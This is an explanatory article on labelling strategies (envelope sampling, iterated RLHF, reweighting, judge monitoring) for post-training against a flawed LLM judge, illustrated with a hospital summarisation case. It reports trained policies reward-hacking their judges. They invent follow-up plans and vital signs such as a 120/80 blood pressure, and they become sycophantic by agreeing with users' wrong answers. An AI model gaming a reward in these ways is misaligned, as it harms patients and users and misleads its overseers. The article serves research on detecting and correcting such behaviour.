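Labeling a random sample of the starting model's outputs can miss the errors that training will exploit. In the hospital example, invented follow-up plans appeared in 1% of the starting model's summaries but in 52% after training with a KL penalty of 0.05. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues work out which outputs to label before training to catch such errors with a small labeling budget.

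### Coverage and recalibration error

They measure the cost of a flawed reward as regret. The target is the expected true reward minus β × KL, and regret is how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy on that target. They prove that

regret ≤ C × V / (2β).

V is the recalibration error, the variance of the gap between the true outcome and the corrected score over the distribution that supplies the labelled outputs. C is the coverage factor, which is large when training could lead to outputs that the hospital seldom labels. It is the largest ratio of an output's probability under a policy to its probability in the labelling distribution, across all outputs and every policy that training would produce from some blend of the corrected score and the true outcome.

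If the hospital labels only the starting model's summaries and leaves the judge uncorrected, V is 0.01, because the judge is wrong about 1% of them. But C is 52, so the bound is about 5. The actual regret is about 0.5, so the bound is too loose to use as a forecast, but it does show how a small average error on the starting model's outputs can become a large loss. Drawing half the labels from the trained policy would cut C to about 2. More than a quarter of the labelled summaries would then contain an invented plan, so the hospital would almost certainly notice the flaw.

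### Envelope sampling

The hospital cannot compute C in advance, because C depends on true outcomes that nobody has collected yet. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that the true outcome and the corrected score both lie close to the current judge's score. They limit the typical size of the difference to M, and how much the difference can vary between any two outputs to S. For each output, they find the highest probability that any policy could give it after training on a reward within these limits. Scaling these probabilities to sum to 1 gives the envelope distribution, which has the lowest worst-case C of any labelling distribution.

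If s is an output's probability under a policy trained against the current judge, its probability under the envelope is proportional to

s / (s + (1 − s)e^(−σ/β)),

where σ is the smaller of S and M/√(s(1 − s)). Suppose σ/β is 3 for two outputs with probabilities 0.5 and 0.01. The formula gives 0.95 and 0.17, so the first output goes from being 50 times as likely as the second to being less than 6 times as likely. The envelope thus favours the outputs that training leads to, but it also includes more of the rarer ones.

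Sampling from the envelope takes one extra training run.

1. Train a temporary policy against the current judge, flaws included.
2. Have it write outputs, and compute the probability s of each.
3. Keep each output with probability e^(−S/β) / (s + (1 − s)e^(−σ/β)), which is higher for less likely outputs.
4. Label the outputs that remain and use the labels to correct the judge.
5. Discard the temporary policy and train the real one, from the starting model, against the corrected judge.

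Step 3 becomes impractical when S/β is large. Keeping one output would have taken 240,000 draws in one simulated setting and 13 million in another. An alternative is to train the temporary policy with a bonus for unlikely outputs, but this has been shown to work only in small artificial settings.

### Eight labelled clinical notes

In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations, and an 8-billion-parameter one judged how complete the notes were. The judge rewarded notes for recording vital signs even when the doctor had never stated them. In one case the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The note listed invented values, including a blood pressure of 120/80 and a heart rate of 72, and the judge gave it full marks.

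GPT-5.6 Terra, standing in for physicians, labelled eight notes, and GPT-5.6 Sol used the labels to rewrite the judge's rubric. The table shows the results after 128 training updates against the judge with the rewritten rubric, pooled over three runs. Quality is Terra's rating from 0 to 1.

| Source of the eight labelled notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
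| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Starting model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Rubrics based on envelope labels gave invented vital signs the lowest score, while those based on the starting model's notes only reduced or capped the score. The size of the benefit is uncertain. The 95% interval for the difference in invented vital signs runs from 5 to 41 percentage points, and one run produced 26 of the 38 bad notes in the middle row. Envelope labels prevented the harm but did not clearly improve the notes, whose quality ended within 0.01 of the untrained model's. Physicians might also have rated the notes differently than Terra did.

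Skipping step 3 and labelling ordinary outputs from the temporary policy worked about as well as using the envelope. After 64 updates with these labels, 1 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs, compared with 4 for envelope labels and 29 for labels from the starting model. The envelope was meant to keep 80% of the temporary policy's notes, so the two methods had 17 of their 24 notes in common. Most of the benefit therefore came from labelling the outputs of a policy trained against the judge, and the envelope formula added little.

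The formula matters more when a judge overrates several kinds of output by different amounts. In a simulation, the judge scored good outputs 0 and four kinds of bad output 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. The temporary policy produced the kind scored 8 about 400 times as often as the kind scored 5. Labels on its outputs corrected only the score of 8 and left the regret above 3.4, while 64 envelope labels reduced the regret to below 0.2.

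### A choice between two answers

The other experiment tested sycophancy, in this case agreement with a user's mistaken belief. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model chose between the right answer to a trivia question and a wrong answer the user had suggested. The judge rewarded agreement with the user. The researchers calculated the effect of training from the formula for the optimal policy instead of training the model.

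The model was wrong 3.1% of the time at the start and 37.7% of the time after training against the uncorrected judge. When the judge was corrected with 256 labels, the error was 33.5% if the labelled outputs came from the starting model and 2.1% if they came from the envelope. Labelling both answers to all 58 questions took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the starting model.

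The set-up exaggerates the difference. Each label corrected the judge only for that answer to that question, whereas a better rubric would have improved its scores on every question. The settings also gave the two possible answers nearly equal weight, so envelope sampling amounted to a coin toss over which one to label. A coin toss works when there are only two answers, but there are too many possible clinical notes to list.

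The theory's guarantee requires the true outcome to lie within the chosen distance of the judge's score, and the hospital usually cannot verify this. A judge with a large unknown flaw might break the assumption.

### Labelling in rounds

Labelling the temporary policy's outputs is in effect one round of iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a common procedure in which developers label pairs of outputs from the latest policy, retrain the reward model, train the policy against it, and repeat. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four such rounds, each with labelled pairs for 1,000 prompts. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences in place of people.

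After the first round, the true scores of policies far from the starting model fell below zero, but by the fourth round, policies at similar distances still had positive scores. This was partly because the later labels were for more useful outputs. A fourth-round reward model trained only on that round's labels did much better than the first-round model, although both had labels for 1,000 prompts and the policy restarted from the same model each time.

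Pooling the labels from every round worked best, but by the fourth round a pooled reward model has four times as many labels as one trained on a single round, so some of its advantage comes from quantity. Wolf and colleagues also averaged the reward models from different rounds, but with the small models this did no better than using the latest one. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

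Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, training could not undo earlier over-optimisation, and the average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The hospital should therefore restart training after correcting a serious flaw in the judge, even though this discards some useful progress.

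*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies a similar loop to hand-written rewards. It uses human preferences to repair the original reward, which may need fewer labels than learning one from scratch.

Labeling in rounds can reveal flaws that no one anticipated, because each round labels outputs from a policy trained against the latest correction. Envelope sampling is meant to find several flaws at once, before the main training run. Neither study compares the two approaches with the same total number of labels.

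### Reweighting old labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to keep a reward model accurate without new labels. They use importance weighting, with each labelled pair getting the weight

w = (probability of both outputs under the current policy) / (probability of both under the starting policy).

If both outputs in a pair are now twice as likely, the pair gets a weight of 4. If one is twice as likely and the other half as likely, the weight is 1. The method retrains the reward model with these weights after every 100,000 training samples. It also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the current policy.

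An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored summaries from the trained 1-billion-parameter policy above reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. The method also beat PPO with larger models and, by a smaller margin, on a chatbot task.

Little of this gain can be credited to the reweighting. In a single-run comparison, PPO had a win rate of 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Changing only the KL penalty raised the win rate to 67.5%, about two thirds of the improvement. The weights were almost equal because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 to control their variance. A pair that had become a million times as likely would get a weight of only 1.014. The comparison did not include retraining the reward model with equal weights, so the rest of the gain may come from retraining alone.

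Without such flattening, a few pairs could dominate the fit. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a largest weight of 10 requires 100 times as many labels as a largest weight of 1 for the same guarantee. Like any importance weighting, the method cannot correct for kinds of output missing from the old labels, such as invented plans.

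### When to label again

Relabelling too often wastes clinicians' time. In the 100-step run by Agnihotri and Kapoor, the gap between the judge's average score and the true success rate stayed roughly constant, so new labels would have changed little. A trigger is meant to save labels by starting relabelling only when there are signs that the calibration has failed.

*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) compared error-based triggers with a fixed schedule for revising a judge's prompt. The judge rated 500 turns of online-shopping conversations from 1 to 5, and an optimiser revised its prompt using human ratings. The fixed schedule allowed six revisions. A trigger started a revision when the judge's average error over the last 20 or 50 rated turns reached 0.4 or 0.6 points. The experiment included an abrupt change in the mix of ratings after turn 214.

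Seven of the eight trigger settings matched or beat the schedule. The most sensitive setting reduced the average error from 0.59 to 0.49 with one optimiser and from 0.53 to 0.47 with another. Both reduced averages are above that setting's threshold of 0.4, so the trigger probably fired at most opportunities, which came every 20 turns. More frequent revision may therefore explain the improvement better than good timing. The experiment also supplied an accurate human rating immediately after every turn, which few real systems could do.

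Revising a prompt on recent cases can make it worse on the next ones. With one optimiser, the judge's error was 58% lower than the untuned judge's just before the change and 12% higher just after it. Kleinkop and colleagues say this is consistent with an overly specialised prompt, but they did not establish the cause.

Netflix's monitoring is closer to what a hospital could manage. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that check short explanations of why Netflix recommends a title. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 new explanations, and the majority verdict counts as the true outcome. An alarm goes off if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any of three measures of agreement. For example, if three raters match the majority 88%, 92% and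 96% of the time, their mean is 92% and their standard deviation is 4 points, so the judge must reach 84% to avoid an alarm on that measure.

This rule allows for weeks when the cases are hard for people too. But a standard deviation from three raters is unreliable. For example, raters at 80%, 90% and 100% would lower the judge's threshold to 70%. The alarm never went off during a five-week test with tens of millions of users, so the test does not show whether the response to an alarm would work. The weekly reviews were still useful because they revealed confusing explanations that met every required criterion. When such a pattern recurs, experts revise the rubric.

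A change in the judge's scores can also come from the judge itself, for example if its provider updates the underlying model. *Who Drifted* (2026) separates the two causes with an anchor set, a collection of labelled cases that aren't used for calibration. The judge regularly rescores some of them. Since the cases and their labels never change, any lasting shift in these scores comes from the judge. If only the scores on new cases shift, the policy or its inputs have probably changed.

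Repeated checks also produce false alarms. If nothing has changed, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats monitoring as change-point detection, which limits false alarms while trying to detect real changes quickly. An alarm might lead to recalibration, human review or the suspension of a feature.

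### Dividing 600 labels

Suppose the hospital can pay for 600 clinicians' verdicts. One reasonable way to divide them is as follows.

| Purpose | Labels | Source of the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Revising the rubric | 100 | Temporary policies trained against the judge |
| Fitting the calibrator | 100 | Starting model, random records |
| Choosing between judges | 100 | Half from the starting model, half from a temporary policy |
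| Checks during training | 150 | Current policy, 50 random records at a time |
| Final test | 150 | Final policy, random records |

No one has tested this protocol as a whole. Standard statistics and the experiments with overfitted prompts and judges support keeping the parts separate. Experiments also support using a temporary policy's outputs, but the clinical labels came from an AI model. The size of each part and the thresholds below are matters of judgement.

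**Revising the rubric.** The hospital trains a temporary policy, labels 50 of its summaries and revises the rubric. It then trains another temporary policy against the revised judge and labels 50 more, because one badly overrated kind of output can crowd out the others, as in the simulation with four kinds. If a flaw affects 5% of a temporary policy's summaries, a batch of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one with that flaw. The hospital has to revise the rubric because Platt scaling would not change the order of the scores.

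**Fitting the calibrator.** The hospital draws the next 100 labels from random records and uses them to fit Platt scaling to each revised judge. A random sample also reveals good summaries that the judge underrates. Outputs from a temporary policy could miss these because the policy may have stopped writing them.

The hospital should not pool random and targeted labels when it estimates an approval rate. If clinicians approve 60% of the random summaries and 30% of an equal number of targeted ones, the pooled rate of 45% is not the approval rate of either model. Similarly, Kong and colleagues deliberately built a benchmark in which about 54% of the explanations were bad, and they do not use it to estimate how often users see a bad one.

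The hospital chooses between at most three finished judges. If all three truly agreed with clinicians 75% of the time and made independent errors, the measured agreement of the highest-scoring judge would be about 3.7 points too high. All summaries of one record stay in the same part of the budget, as in any split.

During training, the hospital labels 50 summaries when the KL divergence from the last checked policy passes a set limit, or when summaries suddenly become longer or leave sections out. Monitoring these triggers requires no labels, but they are based on reasoning rather than experimental evidence. They could also miss a gradual change in content, so the hospital should also set a deadline for each check.

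Each check applies the mean-residual test to the new labels. Each test can use a significance level of 1.7% to keep the chance of a false alarm across three checks at about 5%. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4, an alarm requires a mean residual of about 0.14 in either direction. A true bias of 0.2 would trigger an alarm about 85% of the time, but the test would usually miss a bias of 0.1.

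After an alarm, the hospital adds the 50 labels to its earlier development labels, corrects the judge and restarts training from the original model. It needs new labels for the next check. Wolf and colleagues' results support both pooling the labels and restarting.

**Final test.** The last 150 labels give the final policy's approval rate to within about 7 points. The hospital can compare this with the starting model's approval rate on 150 random summaries, 100 used for fitting and 50 for choosing. Fitting a calibrator on these summaries does not bias the starting model's rate, which depends only on the clinicians' verdicts. The comparison would detect a rise from 60% to 75% about 80% of the time, but would usually miss a rise to 65%.

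If the hospital changes the policy or the judge in response to the result, it should retire the test set and evaluate the next version on new records with new verdicts. Thresholdout's guarantees for reusing a test set require far more than 150 labels. The retired summaries can become the anchor set, as long as they are not used in any later calibration.
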